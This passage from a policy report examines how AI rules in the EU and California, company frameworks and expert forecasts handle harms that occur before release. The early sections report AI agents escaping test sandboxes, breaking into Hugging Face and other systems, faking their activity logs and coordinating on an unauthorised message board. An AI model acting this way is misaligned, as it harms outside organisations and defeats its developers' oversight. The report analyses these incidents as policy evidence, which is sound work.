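The Commission's AI Office gained the power to investigate and fine on 2 August, and sent both companies formal requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Lawyers told journalists that the Act does not cover the tests because of its research exemption. People familiar with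 the matter suggested treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That approach looks more promising because it concerns the conduct of a developer that already has products on the market, so the Commission would not have to show that the escaped model itself was on sale.

If the Act were read broadly enough to require a full risk assessment for every laboratory experiment with a capable model, university groups and small firms might do less research, including research on safety. The Commission could limit this effect by applying the requirement only to companies that already have a model in the most powerful class.

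### Internal models under California's SB 53

California's SB 53 comes closer to addressing harm before release because it mentions internal use. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries stay confidential. The requirement appears on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. According to California State Assembly and statutory texts, the state's incident form must also record whether an incident involved internal use.

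Under this duty, the company writes its own assessment of what it expects to go wrong. Incidents that have already happened fall under the incident rules, which mostly apply only when someone has died or been injured. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law also expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. In August, an official from the emergency office told lawmakers that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

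SB 53's one exception for incidents without injuries covers models that dangerously deceive their own developer outside an evaluation. Investigators found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, but the evaluation limit appears to exclude this. Some of the agents' earlier behaviour happened in training, which the limit doesn't obviously exclude. Someone would still have to show that this behaviour materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

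State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier, vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. He has a point about prevention, since that bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. But the bill treated evaluation as fairly safe. Its ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm did not cover use solely for training or reasonable evaluation, according to LegiPlex, a legislative database.

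After the incident, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to make developers monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to get past another organisation's security and reach its confidential information. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that the legislative session was nearly over by then. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warns that the cost of monitoring could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, but adds that the safeguards may be necessary anyway. A revenue threshold like SB 53's would deal with much of the problem for smaller companies.

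### When the safety test is the hazard

The companies' own frameworks should have been best placed to prevent this, since they apply to capabilities and not only to sales. But OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for models the company rated Critical, and OpenAI first said in August, after the July break-in, that a model might have reached that level for hacking. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts took the break-in as a sign that OpenAI's models had already reached that level.

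A company learns a model's rating by testing it, and the hacking tests ran with reduced safeguards to get an accurate result. The frameworks therefore relied on a dangerous test to decide whether development needed protection. This makes sense when testers only ask a model questions about biology, because a bad answer stays in the laboratory. In a hacking test, however, an agent takes actions that can have effects outside the laboratory.

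OpenAI has since moved the trigger earlier. It now requires automated monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol and uses tools in training or evaluation. When the monitoring raises its most severe alert, staff should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is a company rule, so OpenAI can change it.

### Configuration errors or uncontrolled agents

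Anthropic describes its cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment (whether its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Much supports this reading. The models were mistaken about their situation, someone had left a connection open, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what they did. OpenAI's evidence partly supports it too. When OpenAI repeated the test with the setup and instructions that ChatGPT users get, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Its existing monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

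The configuration reading explains how the models got out better than it explains why they kept going. OpenAI's models had no open connection and used a flaw that nobody knew about. Some agents reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and went ahead, while others refused to join. About 1,200 agents found the shared message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Unauthorised communication had also become more common during training, which a badly configured test in July can't explain.

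Anthropic's cases are mixed as well. Its oldest model, Opus 4.7, recognised in all four runs that the system was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was real, then convinced itself again that it was a simulation. A newer research model stopped when it realised the system was real, but it had already compromised a company. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic about this sequence but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

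The models were trying to pass a test. The phrase "uncontrolled agents" can suggest much more than that, but neither company found models pursuing a secret long-term aim of their own. Hugging Face still suffered the same intrusion, whatever the motive.

On both readings, some harm comes before release, so the 2026 cases count against the simplest form of the release assumption. If the cause was configuration, better isolation should make these accidents rarer, and the first large-scale harm is still likely to come after release, when millions of people use a system. Rules could then keep release as their main trigger and add a security standard for test environments. If the cause lies in how the models behave, the danger should grow with capability. Companies have the strongest models before anyone else does, so duties would have to start during training.

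The known damage so far is small compared with losses from AI fraud, and none of it looks hard to reverse. Exposure after release is also large. Matias and Zhang point out that people had deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026, and that developers had designed half of the downloaded agents to work in unconstrained environments. A regulator that looked only at laboratories would miss these tools.

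### Evidence that would decide between the readings

The most useful experiment would run the same tests on successive models, with secure isolation and clear instructions about which systems are off limits. If escape attempts stay rare as the models improve, configuration was probably the main cause. If they rise with capability despite the clear instructions, better sandboxes will only delay the problem. Even after a hundredfold drop, a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests could still see a few break-ins.

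Mills reports that OpenAI's agents also acted outside the laboratory, putting 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breaching an Australian government website. Investigators should establish whether those agents were running with the safeguards customers get. If they were, a weak test setup can't be the whole explanation.

Outsiders also need fuller access than they have had. The research groups METR and Redwood Research, which reviewed the Hugging Face case, could examine activity from only the 18 days between 26 June and 13 July, although OpenAI had seen warning signs in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards or its response worked. Matias and Zhang add that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators, and that AI incident reports have no standards yet.

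Companies that stay silent distort the evidence further, because a lab that never searched its records looks safer than one that reviewed 141,006 runs. The Commission has asked providers of the most advanced models around the world about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Comparable answers from all of them would show whether OpenAI and Anthropic had unusual problems or were unusually open about common ones.

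## How well experts have forecast the order

Even complete reports from every AI company would cover only harms that have already happened. People who write rules also have to judge which harms are coming, and they mostly rely on experts for that. Some of the experts' predictions about AI are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI specialists from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. Of those surveyed, 214 completed all three rounds.

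The researchers listed 24 risks and asked experts to rate only those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new safeguards for AI, while in the other they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average chance of catastrophe that experts assigned to the five risks they rated most severe.

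| Risk | Experts in the field | No new safeguards | 95% interval | Practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or hacking, whatever sets them off | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (developers or states racing each other) | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
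| False or misleading information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. Any one of these was enough, though they are far from equally severe. Saeri and colleagues concede that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. An expert who put the chance of catastrophe at 20% may have been thinking mostly of financial losses.

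The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. This suggests that many small losses can add up to a catastrophe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a catastrophic outcome as an event, which makes the figures sound more dramatic than they are. One panellist, quoted in PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, also added up individual losses, but for a lower level of harm. If generative AI cost 200 graphic designers a year's pay of $50,000 each, the loss would be $10 million, enough to count as "substantial" harm.

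The researchers calculated the 95% intervals by bootstrapping, or drawing many random samples from the panel's answers and recalculating the average each time. The intervals show how much the average might have changed if the researchers had recruited a different group of similar people, but not how wrong the whole group might be. They overlap a great deal. The 18.0% for power centralization lies inside the intervals of both risks above it, so the study doesn't establish which of the three is most likely to be catastrophic.

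The experts as a group may well be too pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues point out that they were risk specialists without a record of accurate forecasting, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. The researchers say in defense of their figures that they are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms, but two estimates that close can still be about as far apart as 21% and 2%.

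### Severity and order

The experts gave one probability for the whole five years and no dates within it, so the table doesn't show that they expected cyberattacks before concentration of power.

Suppose two harms each have a 20% chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030. The risk of one is spread evenly over the five years, while the other needs a capability that nobody will have until the fifth year. A panel that understood both perfectly would give them the same rating. Yet if both happened, and neither affected the other, the harm with the evenly spread risk would come first nine times out of ten.

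The ratings also tend to be higher for harms that could become enormous than for harms that are already here. Fraud and scams hurt people every day but aren't in the top five. The study's categories don't match the four families of harm, and they leave out lost benefits. "Dangerous capabilities" covers both misuse and accidents, while competitive dynamics is a condition that makes other harms more likely.

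The Forecasting Research Institute has come closer to asking about order. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In May and June 2026, the survey asked when AI would first cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in one event. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that this would happen by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. If it does happen, both groups saw a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 and an even chance that it would come by 2035.

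The panel most often expected the cause to be either an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or a cyberattack. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. So accidents and misuse ranked roughly equally as expected causes, at least for a harm of this size.

The panel saw concentration of political power as a more distant harm. The median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same until 2040. The experts saw a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies in that group would become authoritarian by 2040. The question did not cover market power or the division of income.

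These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the Delphi study. Multiplying the two LEAP medians gives roughly a 16% chance of a major event by 2031, though medians don't multiply exactly. The Delphi panel gave a 21% chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks alone, over a slightly shorter period and with a threshold far higher than 50 deaths. Definitions explain part of the gap, because the Delphi experts could count gradual losses and damage to democracy. Even so, a government would come away with a noticeably different sense of urgency depending on which panel it consulted.

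### What AI could do, and when

Predictions about AI's abilities are the best documented, because tests produce dated scores. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. On four AI questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

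Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) published LEAP's first results in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) later compared eighteen months of forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened. The table includes some of the clearest cases. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million reward.

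| Who and when | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament participants, 2022 | AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad got a 2.3% chance from superforecasters and 8.6% from experts | July 2025 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Murphy and colleagues' experts, 2025 | 60% chance that AI solves a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helps to, by 2040 | September 2026 |
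| Todd, August 2025 | AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | By the end of 2026, AI succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Before the survey closed, AI had already made most of the progress predicted for the year. The 60% forecast isn't strictly wrong, since the event happened before 2040, but it happened fourteen years before that deadline.

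*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, who collected predictions of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Machine learning researchers had corrected their forecasts by the second year, but superforecasters kept predicting scores that were too low.

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about some technologies, so they weren't simply sceptical about technology in general. They expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually did, and they expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was. Overall, individual forecasters easily beat members of the public but did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend.

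The tournament participants who were most accurate on the resolved questions held no consistent view about catastrophe by 2100. Short-term accuracy therefore didn't show whose long-term warnings to trust, although the organisers had hoped it would. This means a government can't yet choose between two expert forecasts of the order of harms by checking who has been right so far.

### Biology, on paper and in the laboratory

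The Forecasting Research Institute also asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 skilled forecasters about AI and man-made epidemics. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert estimated a 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

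Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, a few months after they answered, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models*. Taken literally, the experts' answers meant that the risk had already risen fivefold when the study came out. They also thought safeguards could undo most of the increase. They put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI allowed half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if models were also protected against jailbreaks and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory.

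Some experts made the opposite mistake when predicting the results of the novice biology trial in Massachusetts. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI and 12% of those without it would complete the three core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, with forecasts of 40% and 30%. Superforecasters were closest but still predicted that AI would double the success rate.

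Within a few months, one group of experts underestimated how well AI would do on a written test, and another overestimated what beginners could do with AI in a laboratory. The difference is plausible because a written test measures knowledge, while laboratory work also requires skill with equipment that nobody can learn from text alone. This matters for rules that treat a test score as a sign that harm is near.

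After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the chance of a major man-made outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecast can't be checked until 2029, and even then an uneventful year would provide almost no evidence about its accuracy, because such an outbreak would happen about once in 330 years at 0.3% a year and about once in 67 years at 1.5%.

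### Malicious uses and fake candidates

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018 by Brundage and about 25 co-authors, describes how criminals, terrorists and hostile states might use AI. It forecasts cheaper, better-targeted cyberattacks, impersonation with synthetic voices, attacks with drones or hijacked vehicles, and propaganda that uses fake video. It gives few dates and no probabilities. Belfield, a co-author, describes the horizon as the next five years, but another co-author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, said five to ten years in the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm*. A reader checking the forecasts therefore has to choose between a deadline of early 2023 and one of early 2028.

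The predicted digital harms did occur, though most took longer than five years. In 2019 fraudsters reportedly used an imitation of a chief executive's voice to take about $240,000 from a British energy firm, but reports of AI-assisted hacking rose steeply only after 2023. The International AI Safety Report now finds that criminals and state-sponsored attackers actively use general-purpose AI, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Predictions about physical harms have been less accurate outside war zones. Recent entries about physical systems in the AI Incident Database are mostly accidents, such as robotaxi failures.

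The political prediction is the easiest to track because people kept repeating it. In June 2018 Rebecca Crootof, another co-author of the report, bet a cocktail that a deepfake video would disrupt an election campaign somewhere before the end of the year. The video had to pass two million views before anyone debunked it, according to Political Wire's *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections?* (2018). No known video did so in time.

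The 2020 American presidential election was similar. That October, Malwarebytes' *Deepfakes and the 2020 United States election* found little beyond a crudely distorted animation. Fortune (2020) noted that most deepfakes were still pornographic, although many experts were worried about politics. The political threat was serious, but those experts overlooked the harm that deepfakes were already doing to women.

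Better tools revived the worry before the 2024 elections. McKenzie (2023), in *Is That Real?*, reported that political experts at the University of Virginia feared last-minute fake advertisements could "turn the tide" of an election. In one of the first cases, in January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. But there is no good evidence that a deepfake decided a major election that year, although nobody can rule out small effects in a close race. Techlicious, a consumer technology site, credits quick debunking and notes that many political deepfakes were satire. It contrasts them with a fake video call that led an executive to transfer $25 million to criminals. Journalists and rival campaigns don't watch private calls, so a fake there is much more likely to work.

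### Which errors were larger

The errors about capability have been larger when measured in years. AI researchers' forecasts for the first solution of a famous open problem in mathematics were off by 28 years, and biology experts' forecasts for the virology result were off by at least five. In almost all these cases, AI improved faster than people expected. The main exception is the heads of AI companies, whom Todd found slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

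Errors about harm have mostly gone the other way, with harm predicted too early or overestimated. Crootof's bet was at least six years early, and forecasters expected about five times as many novices to succeed with AI as did. Most of the forecasters Todd reviewed correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. But there are far fewer checkable predictions about harm than about test scores. Warnings about elections mostly came without numbers, so nobody can say how wrong they were.

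The same expert can make both kinds of error, because a capability does harm only after somebody obtains it, chooses to misuse it or relies on it, and the defences fail. A safeguard tied to a capability should therefore be ready years before the median expert's date. But someone who moves a capability forecast from 2030 to 2025 shouldn't automatically make their forecast of the first disaster five years earlier.

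### Scoring a prediction

The usual way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the mathematics gold medal that it reached in July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. On a squared-error score, where 0 is perfect and 1 is worst, the superforecasters got (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95. The experts got (0.086 − 1)², or about 0.84, which is slightly better but still very poor. If AI had fallen short, the superforecasters would have had the better score, 0.0005 against the experts' 0.007.

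The score on a single question is therefore weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so researchers average scores over many questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describes two qualities that lower the average. One is calibration, which means, for example, that events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. The other is resolution, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.

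An average score can barely distinguish good forecasts of rare events from bad ones. If one of ten possible disasters happens, a well-calibrated forecaster who gave each a 10% chance gets an average score of 0.09 (lower is better), while someone who dismissed all ten as impossible gets 0.10. Yet a government that believed the second forecaster would have prepared for none of the disasters.

### Why forecasts of order rarely get a score

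Forecasts of which harm will come first can be scored. A forecaster might give a 60% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will cause $1 billion in damage before a faulty AI system does. But that forecast can't be scored until one of them happens, which could take decades, and it then provides only one data point. The result also depends on the damage threshold chosen for the question, since a lower one could reverse the order.

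Most real warnings are hard to check against what happened. The experts in Virginia said that deepfakes could change an election, a claim that no outcome could have disproved. The Delphi study gives probabilities and a deadline, but its main figures assume that nobody adds safeguards. Companies and governments have been adding them since, including the EU's ban on nudifiers and the White House accord. If little harm occurs, that could mean either that the safeguards worked or that the forecast was too high, as with the restriction on Claude Mythos Preview.

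Small details of wording can also decide whether an event counts towards a forecast. In its 2026 survey, LEAP asked when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave an even chance of this happening by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count because both models had already been released.

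LEAP has tried to deal with vague outcomes by having its own panel decide whether they have happened. For example, it will count artificial general intelligence as having arrived when more than half of the panellists agree that it has. This produces an answer, but forecasters then have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as events, and readers can easily confuse the two. After the panel's launch, the institute had to correct a report that had confused them, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

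Forecasts about concentration of power and lost benefits are even harder to score because, as with incident records, there is seldom a dated event to check them against.

A practical way to improve forecasting is to ask about smaller, nearer events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tracking forecasters on questions that resolve along the way, as a tournament sponsored by the American intelligence research agency IARPA did from 2011 to 2015. A regulator could ask how many AI-assisted break-ins a list will record next quarter, or whether a robotaxi will kill a passenger this year. The answers would soon show which forecasters understand each kind of harm, though they might reveal little about rare disasters.

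Forecasts have also become much cheaper to get. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, and that general chatbots are only about six months behind the specialised systems. It is not yet known whether AI forecasters can do as well on conditional questions, which are the kind a regulator mostly needs. For example, a regulator may want to know how likely a large cyberattack is if a new model stays restricted, and how likely it is if the model goes on sale. Only one of those two forecasts can ever be checked, because the model will either stay restricted or go on sale.

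## What earlier technologies show about regulating in order

Most forecasts about AI are too recent to check, but the first rules for older technologies date back decades, and historians know most of what happened next. Six cases are relevant here: genetic engineering in laboratories, medicines, civil nuclear power, cars, online platforms and genetically modified crops. The useful questions for each are which harm the first rules were meant to prevent, what form the rules took, which harm came first, and how long lawmakers took to correct their mistakes.

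### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, which they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg's group at Stanford combined DNA from a cancer-causing virus with DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The group planned to put the result back into *E. coli*, but Berg stopped after another scientist objected. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) recounts that a committee led by Berg asked colleagues in July 1974 to pause certain experiments, and that apparently everybody did.

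In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to decide whether the pause should end. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for experiments that looked riskier. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned the agreement into guidelines in June 1976. According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), the guidelines bound only researchers with federal money, though most companies chose to follow them.

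These rules were written to prevent an accident that never came. Grace concludes that the dangers were close to non-existent. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, say the fears were greatly overstated but call the episode a remarkable success, because the rules were loosened as evidence came in. Johnson reports that a new version in December 1978 included a procedure for making further changes, that the NIH relaxed containment in January 1980 for some work with the laboratory strain used in about 80% of studies, and that it exempted research with that strain altogether in July 1981.

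In his foreword to a memoir by Donald Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time, the bioethicist LeRoy Walters estimates that all this set research back by two or three years at most. Walters, who served on the NIH's advisory committee, thinks the rules' original strictness did less damage than the lack of any procedure for revising them, which made a proposal to change a rule look like an attempt to break it. Fredrickson also complains that the rules held up the experiments that would have measured the risk.

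The organisers left misuse off the agenda. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, notes that the meeting did not discuss biological weapons because a treaty had apparently dealt with them. Yet the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme, and members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. In June 1982 the NIH's committee again decided against banning the use of recombinant DNA for weapons, on the grounds that the treaty already covered it. The gap in the rules may have mattered little in practice, but only by luck. Grace reports that David Baltimore, one of the organisers, thought natural organisms were still more promising as weapons than engineered ones.

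### Medicines in 1938 and 1962

In 1937 an American company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it as a syrup. The syrup killed about a hundred people, many of them children. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which followed in 1938, required manufacturers to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The drug could go on sale unless the agency objected in time.

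The Act hardly touched the testing stage. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, explains that a company could hand out an unapproved drug for "investigation" with virtually no government supervision. One such drug was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 babies around the world. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, blocked its sale because the tests were inadequate, but more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets had gone to 1,200 American doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. Seidman counts ten affected babies whose mothers took tablets from American sources early in pregnancy.

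Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. Their main new requirement was proof that a drug works, which had nothing to do with birth defects. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 about expensive new drugs of doubtful value, and thalidomide gave his bill the support it needed. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, emphasizes this mismatch. It is right about the main requirement, but the amendments also gave the FDA control over human trials, addressing the gap that thalidomide had exposed.

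### The argument over drug delay

The 1962 amendments led to the best-known attempt to measure benefits lost to regulation. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted drugs whose active ingredient nobody had sold before. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

The count alone proves little, because the number had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman, an economist, built a model from the years 1948 to 1962. It predicted each year's new drugs from the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors about two years earlier, and the stock of drugs already available. The model reproduced the fall after 1959. For the years after 1962, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, roughly 25 more than companies introduced. Peltzman attributed the whole difference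 to the amendments.

According to Seidman's summary, Peltzman estimated that the change saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but cost them $300–400 million because fewer drugs and less information reached them and another $50 million because competition weakened. The estimated net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas point out in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that it is risky to credit a law with everything a model can't explain. Peltzman's model left out other changes around 1962. Researchers may have used up the easiest discoveries. Thalidomide may have frightened doctors and companies away from new drugs even without the law, and advances in toxicology may have made testing more expensive anyway.

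In its defence, the FDA also argued that only unimportant drugs had disappeared. Grabowski and colleagues find little support for this. Drugs introduced from 1957 to 1961 made up 20% of prescription drug sales in 1961, while those introduced from 1967 to 1971 made up 5.5% in 1971. If companies had dropped only unimportant drugs, the share of sales from new drugs should have fallen much less.

Comparing the United States with Britain helps separate the causes, because anything that affected both countries equally cancels out. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. Fear after thalidomide doesn't explain this well, since Britain had sold the drug and had far more victims. The comparison therefore suggests that American regulation reduced the flow of new drugs, but not that it caused the whole decline.

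Whether patients were worse off is a separate question. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared individual drugs and concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained from its caution. When senators pressed Peltzman to name a valuable drug that Americans couldn't get, he mentioned oxprenolol and practolol, a British heart drug that suited some patients with asthma. In 1975 practolol's maker withdrew the tablets from general use after they had damaged some patients' eyes, while oxprenolol stayed on sale in Britain. One bad example doesn't refute the general argument, but it shows how much the answer can depend on when someone weighs the benefits and harms.

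In 1974 a senior FDA official retracted the agency's claim that Americans were not missing out on drugs. According to Seidman's sources at the agency, it had approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972 because one sceptical official could block them. Political pressure mostly favoured caution. The FDA's commissioner said he could not find a single hearing in which Congress had investigated a failure to approve a drug. That changed when the patients who needed new drugs became visible. Econlib describes how AIDS activists protested outside the agency's headquarters in October 1988. In 1992 Congress set target times for reviews and charged companies fees to fund the reviews.

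Peltzman's 1973 paper left out drug safety, so it doesn't account for harm that the new trial rules may have prevented. The Cato Institute says it knows of no published study showing that drugs are safer now than in the thalidomide era, but that may be because nobody has been able to measure the difference. The harm from delay also varies with the disease. *Peltzman Revisited*, which uses recent data, finds unprecedented net benefits from the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020, when each month of waiting did great harm.

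### Civil nuclear power

America's first nuclear law, in 1946, kept the technology in government hands, largely to prevent misuse by stopping knowledge of the atomic bomb from spreading. A second law in 1954 let private companies build reactors under licence, and safety officials began to focus on accidents. They worried most about a sudden break in one of the large pipes that carry cooling water, and in the early 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's predecessor held controversial hearings on whether emergency cooling could cope with such a break.

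Two serious accidents at US nuclear plants began with a small mistake or fault. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a lit candle to look for air leaks and set fire to a seal. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then wrote new fire rules. In 1979 a valve at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stuck open. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, but no major release of dangerous radiation followed. Afterwards the commission paid much more attention to operator training, human error and small equipment failures.

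In 1975 the Commission published the first full calculation of how likely different reactor accidents were. It found that small leaks and human mistakes contributed more to the danger than the large pipe break did. When the Three Mile Island accident happened four years later, the rules still reflected the older, less accurate forecast.

The misuse that the 1946 law was meant to prevent also happened. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The test injured nobody and never appeared in any accident statistics, but it was much harder to reverse than the damage at Three Mile Island, because a country can't easily unlearn how to build a bomb. So the order of harms in nuclear technology depends on what "first" means. The first accident to make a large area uninhabitable for decades came later, at Chernobyl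 in 1986.

### Cars before and after 1966

Safety officials long blamed car crashes on drivers and roads, and until the 1960s their efforts left out the vehicle itself (Weingroff, 2021, *A Moment in Time*). States licensed drivers, set speed limits and straightened bends, while manufacturers sold cars with rigid steering columns and no seat belts. Officials anticipated the right kind of harm but overlooked one of its causes, the design of the car.

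The US government gained the power to set vehicle safety standards in 1966, and no single disaster prompted the change. In 1965 a lawyer, Ralph Nader, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a book about dangerous car design. General Motors hired private detectives to look into his life, and in 1966 its president had to apologise to a Senate committee. President Lyndon Johnson signed the safety law that September, and told his guests that traffic had killed nearly three times as many Americans that century as all the country's wars. By then traffic was killing about 50,000 people a year, according to *This Day In History*, and the standards applied only to new cars, from the 1968 model year.

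It is hard to show how much the law helped. The United States had about 24 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 1921, 5.5 in 1966 and about 1.3 in 2023. The rate fell by roughly three quarters before the federal standards and by about the same proportion afterwards. Better roads, better hospitals and more experienced drivers reduced it in both periods. The most detailed estimate, which the road safety regulator published in 2015, is based on how well each piece of equipment protects people in a crash. By that estimate, vehicle safety technology saved about 600,000 lives from 1960 to 2012, but the total includes equipment that manufacturers might have fitted without a law.

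### Online platforms under the 1996 shield

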